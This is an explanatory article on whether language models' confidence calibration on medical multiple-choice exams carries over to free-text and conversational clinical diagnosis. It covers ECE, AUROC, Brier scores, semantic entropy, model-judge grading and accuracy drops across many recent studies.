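# Does a language model's confidence on medical multiple-choice tests carry over to open-ended clinical reasoning?

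## Confidence, calibration and what it would mean for them to transfer

Researchers have tested the medical knowledge of large language models mostly with multiple-choice exam questions. Some of these tests also record the model's confidence in each answer and compare it with how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if the two match, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. But clinical work seldom supplies a list of possible answers. Doctors have to formulate a diagnosis or plan themselves, often while facts are still coming in, and it isn't obvious how well a model's calibration on an exam predicts the reliability of its confidence in that setting.

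A case from *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference. A 55-year-old man in intensive care suddenly develops small blisters across his trunk and arms. Surgeons had removed part of his small bowel, and he then developed sepsis, fevers and respiratory failure. He lies tightly wrapped in blankets, and the blisters break only under firm pressure. The diagnosis is miliaria crystallina, a rash caused by sweat trapped in blocked ducts.

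An exam would list that diagnosis with three distractors (wrong options written to look plausible), perhaps shingles, a drug reaction and bullous pemphigoid, and the model would pick a letter. The free-text version gives the same description without the options, so the model has to produce the name itself. To check whether that name matches the reference answer, Johri and colleagues use a model judge, a second language model that compares the two disease names and allows for synonyms.

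In the conversation version, the model doesn't get the description. Another language model plays the patient, who opens with a sudden blistering rash on the chest and arms and answers questions in lay language. The patient mentions the blankets only if one of the model's questions prompts it. Johri and colleagues end some of these conversations with four answer options and others with none, so a test can withhold facts without also removing the options, or the reverse. For instance, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, reveal exam cases piece by piece, and in one arm they show the answer options from the start.

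In all three versions, a hospital would want a confidence figure to decide which answers a clinician must check. The model saves little work if a clinician rechecks everything, but its errors reach patients if nobody does. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a gate, which accepts answers whose confidence reaches a threshold and refers the rest to a clinician. How well a gate works is measured by its coverage, which is the share of cases it accepts, and the error rate among those cases. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind for emergency diagnoses and set the threshold so that about half the cases would pass without review.

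Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* that confident wrong answers are dangerous and a system that doubts everything is of little use.

Suppose the hospital will tolerate one error in twenty among the answers nobody checks. It could accept every answer with a confidence of 95% or above, which works only if answers given 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. Or it could have physicians grade a few hundred of the model's answers and look for the cutoff above which only one in twenty is wrong. This second method can work even if the confidence figures are badly off, as long as right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. The first method relies on calibration and the second on discrimination, and a model can have one without the other.

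### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups each ten percentage points wide, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

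Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the fraction of those that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. A perfect ECE is zero. Because the formula takes absolute values, it doesn't show whether the model was too sure or too hesitant. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, does show this. If a model is too sure in every group, the two measures differ only in their units, so a gap of 24 points means an ECE of 0.24.

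*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists two weaknesses of ECE: its value depends on how many groups the researcher chooses, and a highly accurate model can score deceptively well by giving every answer the same high confidence. For example, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and reports 90% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, but a hospital can't use that confidence to choose which cases to review. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) makes the same point about confidence scores in software work, where a score that doesn't distinguish between instances can't support a threshold.

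Telling instances apart is discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

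An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving every confidence the model reported would change its calibration but not its AUROC. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note that any rescaling that preserves the order also leaves unchanged how many cases a gate can accept at a given error rate, provided the hospital adjusts its threshold.

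The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains how the score splits into a part for calibration and a part for discrimination. If the answers fall into groups that each share one confidence value $c_k$, with $n_k$ answers and accuracy $a_k$ in each group and accuracy $\bar a$ overall, then

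$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

The last term depends only on accuracy. It is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A highly accurate model's Brier score therefore tends to get worse on harder questions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on both the easier and the harder ones. This makes the Brier score awkward for comparing exam questions with free text, since models get fewer answers right without answer options.

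### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

All of these measures require a confidence figure. There are three main ways to get one, and removing the answer options affects each differently.

The simplest method is stated confidence, which means asking the model how sure it is. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ask for either a percentage or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they convert to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The request can come with the question or afterwards. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) obtain an answer, then show the model the question and its answer and ask for a certainty score. Stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals and takes little computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a system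 that works in steps can supply a new figure at every step.

A model can be asked for its confidence in the same words whether it answers with a letter or a sentence, but what the number refers to is less clear when the answer is a sentence. Ninety percent confidence in option B means a 90% chance that B is the best of the four options. Ninety percent confidence in "miliaria crystallina, caused by fever and tight blankets; cool the patient and observe" might refer to the name of the disease alone, or to the cause and treatment as well. If the judge grades only the name, the model may have given its confidence in a more demanding claim than the one being graded.

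Before writing each token (a piece of text, often a word or part of one), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These token probabilities give a convenient measure of confidence on fixed-option questions, because the option letters cover every permissible answer. The researcher reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer belongs, perhaps 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and takes the largest as the model's confidence.

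A sentence has no such short list. Testoni and Calixto describe the change as one from a finite set of answers to the set of all possible strings, which nobody can enumerate. The probability of one particular sentence $s$ in reply to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_i p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give two reasons why this product is a poor measure of confidence. The first is that it shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has probability 0.95, a ten-token answer scores 0.60 and a twenty-token answer 0.36, even though the extra words may add only politeness. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean per token, which gives 0.95 for both answers, but Kuhn and colleagues find little theoretical justification for doing so. The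 second reason is that different wordings of the same answer share its probability. A model might put all its probability on miliaria crystallina but divide it evenly between the bare name and "This is miliaria crystallina". Neither wording can then score above 0.5, even though both give the same diagnosis.

In the P(True) method, the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the single token "true" as the measure of confidence. The proposed answer can be a letter or a paragraph, so the method works the same way for multiple-choice and open-ended questions. However, it asks the model to judge an answer, which is not quite the same as producing one.

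Sample consistency measures confidence without using the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it writes, and counts how often the answers agree. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) separates the choice of how to draw the samples from the choice of how to combine them. The simplest way to combine them is the vote share, so if seven runs out of ten pick option B, the confidence in B is 70%. Counting is straightforward when the question lists its options. Testoni and Calixto draw ten long answers per question and group them by the option each one picks. They shuffle the options each time so that a preference for some position in the list isn't mistaken for agreement.

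Free text removes the labels, and somebody has to decide which answers agree. Semantic entropy is the best-known procedure for this. As Kuhn and colleagues first set it out, it starts from a batch of sampled answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes that call. The procedure then adds up the probabilities within each group $c$ and computes the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups:

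$$SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the example of asking a model for the capital of France. Suppose it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty. When token probabilities are unavailable, they instead count how many samples fall in each group.

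Grouping answers is difficult in medicine. "Miliaria crystallina" implies "miliaria", but "miliaria" doesn't imply "miliaria crystallina", since the condition has other forms. A strict rule that answers must imply each other to share a group would separate these two and count the difference as uncertainty. Whether that uncertainty is real depends on whether the subtype would change the treatment, which the rule doesn't take into account. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar case from general knowledge, where some answers name a full date and others only the year. They also give a medical example where answers that differ by a single letter must be in separate groups. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names G12D.

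Runs can also agree on a wrong answer. If all ten runs call the man's rash shingles, the vote share is 100% and the semantic entropy is zero, even if he has something else. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently.

With ten samples, entropy runs from zero when they all agree to about 2.3 when they all disagree. Researchers can use it directly to rank answers and compute an AUROC, but they have to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 before they can calculate an ECE, and the ECE depends partly on the conversion.

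### What "transfer" could mean

Calibration on exam questions could carry over to free text in at least three senses, and the same data can support one of them and refute another:

- Does 90% still mean 90% right? This concerns the level of the figures. A hospital that takes them at face value needs the answer to be yes.
- Does higher confidence still mark the likelier answer? This concerns ranking, and it is enough for a hospital that can set its own threshold on graded free-text answers.
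- Does the model or method with the best calibration on exams stay the best on free text? A hospital choosing between products on the strength of published exam results is relying on this.

An invented example shows how a model's confidence can stay the same while its calibration gets worse. A model answers 100 questions and reports 90% confidence on each. With the options shown, it gets 88 right. All the answers fall into one confidence group, so the ECE is |0.88 − 0.90| = 0.02, which is excellent. Without the options, the model still reports 90% confidence on each of the same questions but gets only 66 right, so the ECE rises to |0.66 − 0.90| = 0.24. The overconfidence gap grew from 2 points to 24 because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same.

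If confidence is always 90%, every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 in both formats and there is no discrimination to preserve. Suppose instead that 50 answers have 95% confidence and 50 have 85%, which still averages 90%. The totals of 88 and 66 stay the same. The table shows one way the exam answers could divide between the two confidence levels, and two ways the free-text answers could.

| | Right among the 50 at 95% | Right among the 50 at 85% | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
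|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options shown | 47 | 41 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| No options, ranking survives | 39 | 27 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| No options, ranking lost | 33 | 33 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Both free-text rows have the same ECE and almost the same Brier score, but their consequences for the hospital are very different. Suppose its gate accepts answers given with 95% confidence and refers the rest to clinicians. With the options shown, 3 of the 50 accepted answers are wrong. In the free-text row where the ranking survives, 11 of the 50 accepted answers are wrong, which is far too many for an unchecked diagnosis, but the clinicians at least review the half with more errors, where 23 of 50 are wrong. Where the ranking is lost, 17 of 50 are wrong in both the accepted and the referred answers, so the gate is no better than choosing cases for review at random.

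Relabelling the confidence levels can fix calibration in both situations, but it can't restore a lost ranking. Where the ranking survives, relabelling 95% as 78% and 85% as 54% brings the ECE to zero and keeps the AUROC at 0.63. Where the ranking is lost, the only calibrated label for every answer is 66%. This also brings the ECE to zero, but the hospital can't use it to tell which patients' answers are more likely to be wrong. In both cases, the new labels come from graded free-text answers and could not have been worked out from the exam results.

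The model that is best calibrated on the exam may not be the best calibrated on free text. In the original version of the example, the model reports 90% confidence on every answer. Suppose a second model reports 70% on every answer and gets 82 right with the options and 64 without. Its ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.06 while the first model's rises from 0.02 to 0.24, so their order reverses. The second model is no better at recognising its mistakes. Its 70% was too low for the exam and happens to be close to its accuracy on free text. A model that reports low confidence can gain in this way whenever the questions get harder, so a ranking of models by exam calibration may partly reflect how well each model's usual level of confidence suits the difficulty of that exam. Testing whether the ranking carries over requires a fair number of models in both formats, since the order of only two would agree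 half the time by chance.

Comparing ECE values across formats can also mislead, because researchers don't always count the same things. Some score only the answer the model chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four options, treating each as a separate claim with its own confidence. Suppose a model puts 90% confidence on its chosen letter, splits the remaining 10% evenly over the other three, and chooses correctly on 66 questions out of 100. Counting only the chosen letters, its ECE is 0.24. Counting all 400 options, the chosen letters are a quarter of the total and contribute 0.06. The 300 unchosen options have 3.3% confidence each and are correct 11.3% of the time, which contributes another 0.06. The ECE is then 0.12, half as large for the same model on the same questions. Free text has no unchosen options to include in the average, so an exam figure of 0.12 and a free-text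 figure of 0.24 can describe the same overconfidence.

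## How well models judge their answers to medical exam questions

Most of the evidence on calibration in medicine comes from a few sets of exam questions. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each question has a list of options with one answer marked correct, so researchers can grade thousands of responses without a physician.

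In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of six models on the same 2,000 medical exam questions from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model first explained its answer and picked an option. In a second prompt, the researchers repeated the question with that answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

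| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The two best-calibrated models have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about six percentage points, but their true error may be smaller. Each figure is a mean over specialties with only 100 questions each, and chance inflates an ECE computed on so few questions. A perfectly calibrated model that reported 90% confidence on all 100 would seldom get exactly 90 right, so its ECE would average about two points (0.02) instead of zero.

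The average expected calibration error (ECE) across the six models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. The models were also most accurate on skin and least accurate on social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues didn't control for difficulty, so the differences in calibration may mainly reflect how hard the questions were. They also warn that results on MedMCQA may not carry over to open-ended clinical reasoning.

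A second test on MedMCQA gives similar figures for the two models also included in the first. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 500 questions and state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.9% and its accuracy was 78.4%, for an ECE of 0.119. GPT-5's average confidence was 80.9% and its accuracy was 82.8%, for an ECE of 0.040. The small open model Mistral-7B got half the questions wrong with an average confidence of 98.7%.

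Wrong answers given with confidence above 80% made up 18% of all GPT-4o's answers, which is more than four in five of its errors. For GPT-5, they made up 3.4% of all answers, or one in five of its errors. Part of that improvement comes from GPT-5 reporting lower confidence overall.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In the most detailed studies of this problem, which used now-outdated models from 2023 and 2024, stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

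*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from five specialties, each in three wordings, for a total of 1,965. The models had to divide 100% confidence among the four options. Across all 12, mean confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The largest difference reported in the abstract is GPT-4o's 5.4 points, but the paper's table lists 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

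GPT-4o was underconfident in this test, with mean confidence of 63% and accuracy of 74%. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked it for a single number, its mean confidence was 91%. The two tests used different questions, but this test's instruction to spread 100% over four options probably explains much of the gap. Even on multiple-choice questions, stated confidence depends on how researchers ask for it.

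*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports a similar result for a newer model, ChatGPT-5. The correlation between the model's stated confidence and its correctness was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. But judging from the reported p-values, the test used only about a hundred questions, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

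Token probability separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in nine models on 2,522 American questions from MedQA. Each model gave a letter and a confidence score in one short reply, and the researchers recorded the probability the model had assigned to that letter. Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, whether the answer was right or wrong. AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For token probability, it ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

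The difference between token probability and stated confidence would matter to a hospital that used a cutoff to decide which answers to send for review. At the best cutoff on GPT-4o's token probability, 98% of the answers above the cutoff were right, as were 66% of those below it. At the best cutoff on its stated confidence, 95% of the answers above and 79% of those below were right, so a larger share of the answers sent for review would not have needed it.

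Brier scores were also better (lower) for token probability, but only slightly for GPT-4o, at 0.09 against 0.10 for stated confidence. Smaller models did far worse by either method. Phi-3-Mini scored 0.42 with stated confidence, and Gemma 2-9b scored 0.35 even with token probability. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so reporting 89% confidence on every question would also have scored about 0.10 (0.89 × 0.11), without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier scores therefore barely reflect the large difference in AUROC. Bentegeac and colleagues restrict their findings to single-letter answers.

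Models can also be severely overconfident and still separate their right answers from their wrong ones well. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, gave four open models 1,552 questions from the Spanish residency exam and measured the probability the models assigned to each option number. Mean confidence was between 91% and 99%, while accuracy was between 62% and 76%. ECE was therefore high, from 0.21 to 0.29, but AUROC was still 0.76 for the smallest model and 0.80 for the other three.

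One of the exams took place in January 2026, after the release of all four models, so its questions can't have been in their training data. The models did slightly better on it than on the older exams, and their confidence hardly changed. Memorised questions therefore don't seem to explain the result.

The same study compared Gemma-3-27B, a general model, with MedGemma-27B, a version of it with further medical training. MedGemma was better calibrated, with an ECE 0.026 lower, but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower too. It reported lower confidence throughout, and its AUROC was practically the same, so its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

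Another of their tests may matter more for clinical reasoning. They asked the models to justify accepting or rejecting each option on 108 questions with commentary by physicians, and a model judge compared the reasons with the commentary. Between 13% and 38% of the right answers came with at least one wrong option rejected for a bad reason, and the models were no less confident in those answers than in their other right answers. The judge misread some negatively worded options, which inflates these percentages, and no physician checked its grading. Still, a high probability on the right letter was poor evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

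### Long answers with the options in view

Testoni and Calixto made the broadest comparison of methods for estimating confidence, testing ten open models on 1,810 questions. Of these, 870 came from MedQA and MedMCQA and covered six common specialties, and 940 covered less-tested fields such as occupational therapy. The methods included token probabilities over the whole answer, stated confidence and semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. Semantic entropy did best overall on both calibration and discrimination.

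In a run with fairly random sampling, Llama-3.1-70B got 78% of the questions right, with an AUROC of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.04. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B got only 42% right but also had an AUROC of 0.87, with an ECE of 0.10. Evidently, even a weak model's answers can vary more across samples on the questions it gets wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues, by contrast, found that token probability and stated confidence both separated right answers from wrong ones better in the more accurate models.

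Reliability varied a good deal by specialty and question type. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated at about 85%. Questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model tuned on biomedical text, had the highest accuracy on them but the worst calibration and discrimination. A surgical department would not see this in an average over a whole exam.

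Semantic entropy requires many answers per question, so Testoni and Calixto also tested a method that requires only one, using two models that write out their reasoning. They fitted a regression to predict correctness from the length of the reasoning, the number of self-addressed questions in it and the number of times "Wait" appeared. The regression predicted correctness almost as well as semantic entropy did.

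The models in this study wrote long answers, but the prompt listed all four options and told the model to start with the letter of its choice. Answers counted as agreeing if they gave the same letter, so semantic entropy here measured only how ten answers spread over four options. A diagnosis missing from the list could not be counted. The study is therefore not evidence about free text. Testoni and Calixto describe fully open-ended questions as crucial for clinical realism and leave them to future work.

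### Why a higher exam score lowers ECE

Some of the best calibration figures come from an orthopaedic exam. Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, gave models from several developers 702 text-only questions and asked them to state their confidence on 400. Claude Opus 4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023, compared with 0.214 for the older GPT-4. But GPT-4 got 69.7% of the questions right, and the newer reasoning models all scored at least 14 percentage points higher. If GPT-4 had gained those points while reporting the same confidence, its ECE would have fallen too.

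The arithmetic is short. Suppose a model reports the same confidence $q$ on every question and gets a fraction $a$ right, with $a$ no higher than $q$. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=q-a,\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2$$

For any $q$ above one half, both decrease linearly as accuracy rises. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) derives this relationship and finds a correlation of −0.67 between calibration error and accuracy across common model families and tasks.

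*From Small to Large* (2026) reports the accuracy of fourteen current models on four sets of medical questions. To show how large the effect can be, the table below pairs the accuracies of one of them, Mistral Large 3, with an invented confidence of 95% on every question.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE at a constant 95% | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.8% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
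| MedBullets | 82.2% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| MedMCQA | 80.8% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| PubMedQA | 77.4% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

On MedQA, this imaginary model matches the ECE of the best models Boie and colleagues tested, despite an AUROC of 0.50. On PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research papers, its ECE is three times as high.

If a model's confidence varies but always stays above 90%, all its answers fall into the top group, and ECE is the distance between its accuracy and its average confidence. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* reports that ChatGPT-5.2 got 96% of 500 multiple-choice questions right. At that accuracy, a model with confidence always above 90% would have an ECE of at most 0.06, compared with at least 0.24 at 66% accuracy.

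All this assumes that confidence stays high when questions get harder. If a model's confidence fell as much as its accuracy, its expected calibration error (ECE) would stay the same. Tests outside medicine suggest that models lower their confidence too little. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the difficulty of one task in four steps and found that overconfidence grew with each increase. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between ECE and accuracy in reasoning models, whose overconfidence was hardest to see on datasets where their accuracy was nearly perfect.

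More accurate models aren't always better calibrated. In the study by Boie and colleagues, GPT-5-nano was less accurate than GPT-4o but had a lower ECE. On the orthopaedic questions, OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 93.6%, but its ECE was 0.181, nearly as bad as GPT-4's. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, which was about 0.064 if the 400 questions were about as easy as the full set. At least 0.117 would then come from o3 reporting too little confidence. A gate that used o3's reported confidence to decide which answers to refer to clinicians would refer many correct ones, whereas a gate that used GPT-4's would let errors through.

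### Newer models and harder questions

The newest models with calibration figures in these exam studies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. There is less evidence for models released in 2026, and it is less direct. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini Pro 3 on 200 responses each about blistering diseases of the mouth. The models chose among four fixed diagnoses, though this wasn't an exam. Claude had an ECE of 0.251 and Gemini 0.083, but their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.109. Claude must therefore have been more accurate, or better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, to offset its worse calibration.

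*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, none of which was specifically medical. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. Later releases may therefore not all have improved on the 2025 figures.

Current models' accuracy still depends heavily on the exam. In *From Small to Large*, every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. If a model were equally confident on both exams, any overconfidence would be greater on MedBullets by the same number of points its accuracy fell.

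Confidence can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) computed three confidence measures from the probabilities of the first answer token. Their AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.89 on MedQA and on MMLU-Pro, a general test. On MedXpertQA, a harder set of medical questions, it was between 0.45 and 0.47, so wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than right ones. A confidence-based gate that worked well on MedQA would have done no better than chance on MedXpertQA, even though both tests are multiple-choice.

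## What happens to accuracy when the answer options are removed

Almost all the results so far come from questions that show the answer options. Models usually get fewer questions right when the options are removed. Most studies of this drop measure only accuracy, but they are still relevant to calibration, because a model that becomes less accurate also becomes more overconfident unless its confidence falls too. Part of the drop comes from how researchers convert the questions and grade the answers, and mistakes in either step can make a model look more overconfident than it is.

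### Turning an exam question into a free-text question

The conversion has four steps: drop the questions that make no sense without options, reword the rest, collect the models' answers, and grade them.

Deciding which questions to drop can be difficult. One MedMCQA question begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is" and continues with four descriptions of a child's tooth. Without the descriptions, any true statement about the tooth is a fair answer, so the question must be dropped. In another, the test-taker must pick out a tool used in gene editing, and the key (the answer the examiners marked correct) is CRISPR. The problem with a free-text version of this question is less obvious. Biologists also edit genes with tools called TALENs, so a model that gave that answer would be right but wouldn't match the key.

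Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, used search patterns to find exam questions whose wording suggested they could be answered without the options. Six medical experts later graded a sample of the answers and discarded 167 of 1,200 samples because the question was unclear, poor or outdated. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, used a language model to classify whether each question could be converted to an open-ended one and, if so, to write the new version. Their selection therefore depends on that model's classification of which questions are answerable without options.

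Rewording a multiple-choice question as an open-ended one mostly means changing "Which of the following is the most likely cause?" to "What is the most likely cause?" However, the examinee also uses the options to judge how specific to be. If all four are species of bacteria, the examinee can tell that "a bacterial infection" is not enough. The researcher can add an instruction to name the organism, but that reveals that an organism is responsible.

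In either format, a model can give answers in a form that the researcher can't score. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 13% on multiple-choice questions and 43% on free text. Random guessing would probably have beaten 13%, so the scoring program must have failed to read many of the model's choices. Lasik and colleagues raised Meditron3-70B's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions from 17% to 56% by changing the instructions and restricting the model to permitted answer letters. A difference of 20 or 30 points between formats can therefore have little to do with medical ability.

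Grading by exact wording doesn't work for free text. In tests by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, 11% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's short answers matched the wording of the answer key, while a model judge accepted 49%. Free-text answers therefore have to be graded by physicians, who are slow and expensive, or by a model judge.

### How reliable the grading is

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared nine language models with ten physicians as graders of answers from five models, which had filled in the missing term on German medical flashcards. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of physicians averaged 0.61. The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the physicians' consensus,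 compared with 0.71 for a single physician.

So the best judge was about as good as one more physician. But physicians disagreed fairly often even on flashcards, where the answer is usually short, and no judge can be more accurate than the standard it is measured against. Four of the five models that both answered and judged also graded their own answers more leniently than judges from other model families did. Physicians more often declined to grade as the questions got harder, while seven of the nine judges declined in at most about one case in 200.

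The Polish study found weaker agreement between its experts and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a kappa of 0.65 on 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 of the answers and the judge accepted 270. Together, these figures imply that the experts and the judge disagreed on about one answer in six. On this sample, the judge would therefore overstate a model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points and understate its overconfidence gap by the same amount.

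A senior physician then reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some answers included unnecessary content that contained a mistake. Others used invented terms, half Polish and half English. In some cases, the model answered a reasonable reading of the question that the examiners hadn't intended. Removing the answer options caused this last problem, since they would have shown which reading was intended.

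Grading mistakes also affect measured discrimination. If a judge randomly marks some correct answers wrong, including ones the model was confident in, AUROC moves towards 0.5 even though the model's confidence tracked correctness well.

### Twelve models with and without the options

The largest recent comparison is in *From Small to Large*, where Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets with and without the answer options. They left out PubMedQA because its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so hiding the options changes nothing. Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't among the models tested, judged the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

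| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points | Tokens per question without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 490 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 900 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 400 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 990 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 1,270 |
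| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 570 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 180 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 210 |

The last column divides each model's total token count, which includes the prompt, by the number of questions.

Removing the options changed the models' scores much more than their order. The top four stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the two accuracy columns is 0.91. The main exception near the top is MedGemma 27B, which fell from fifth place to eighth. It finished behind GPT-OSS 20B, which had trailed it by almost nine points with the options shown. On these questions, a model's exam score was a good guide to its rank on free text, but not to its accuracy.

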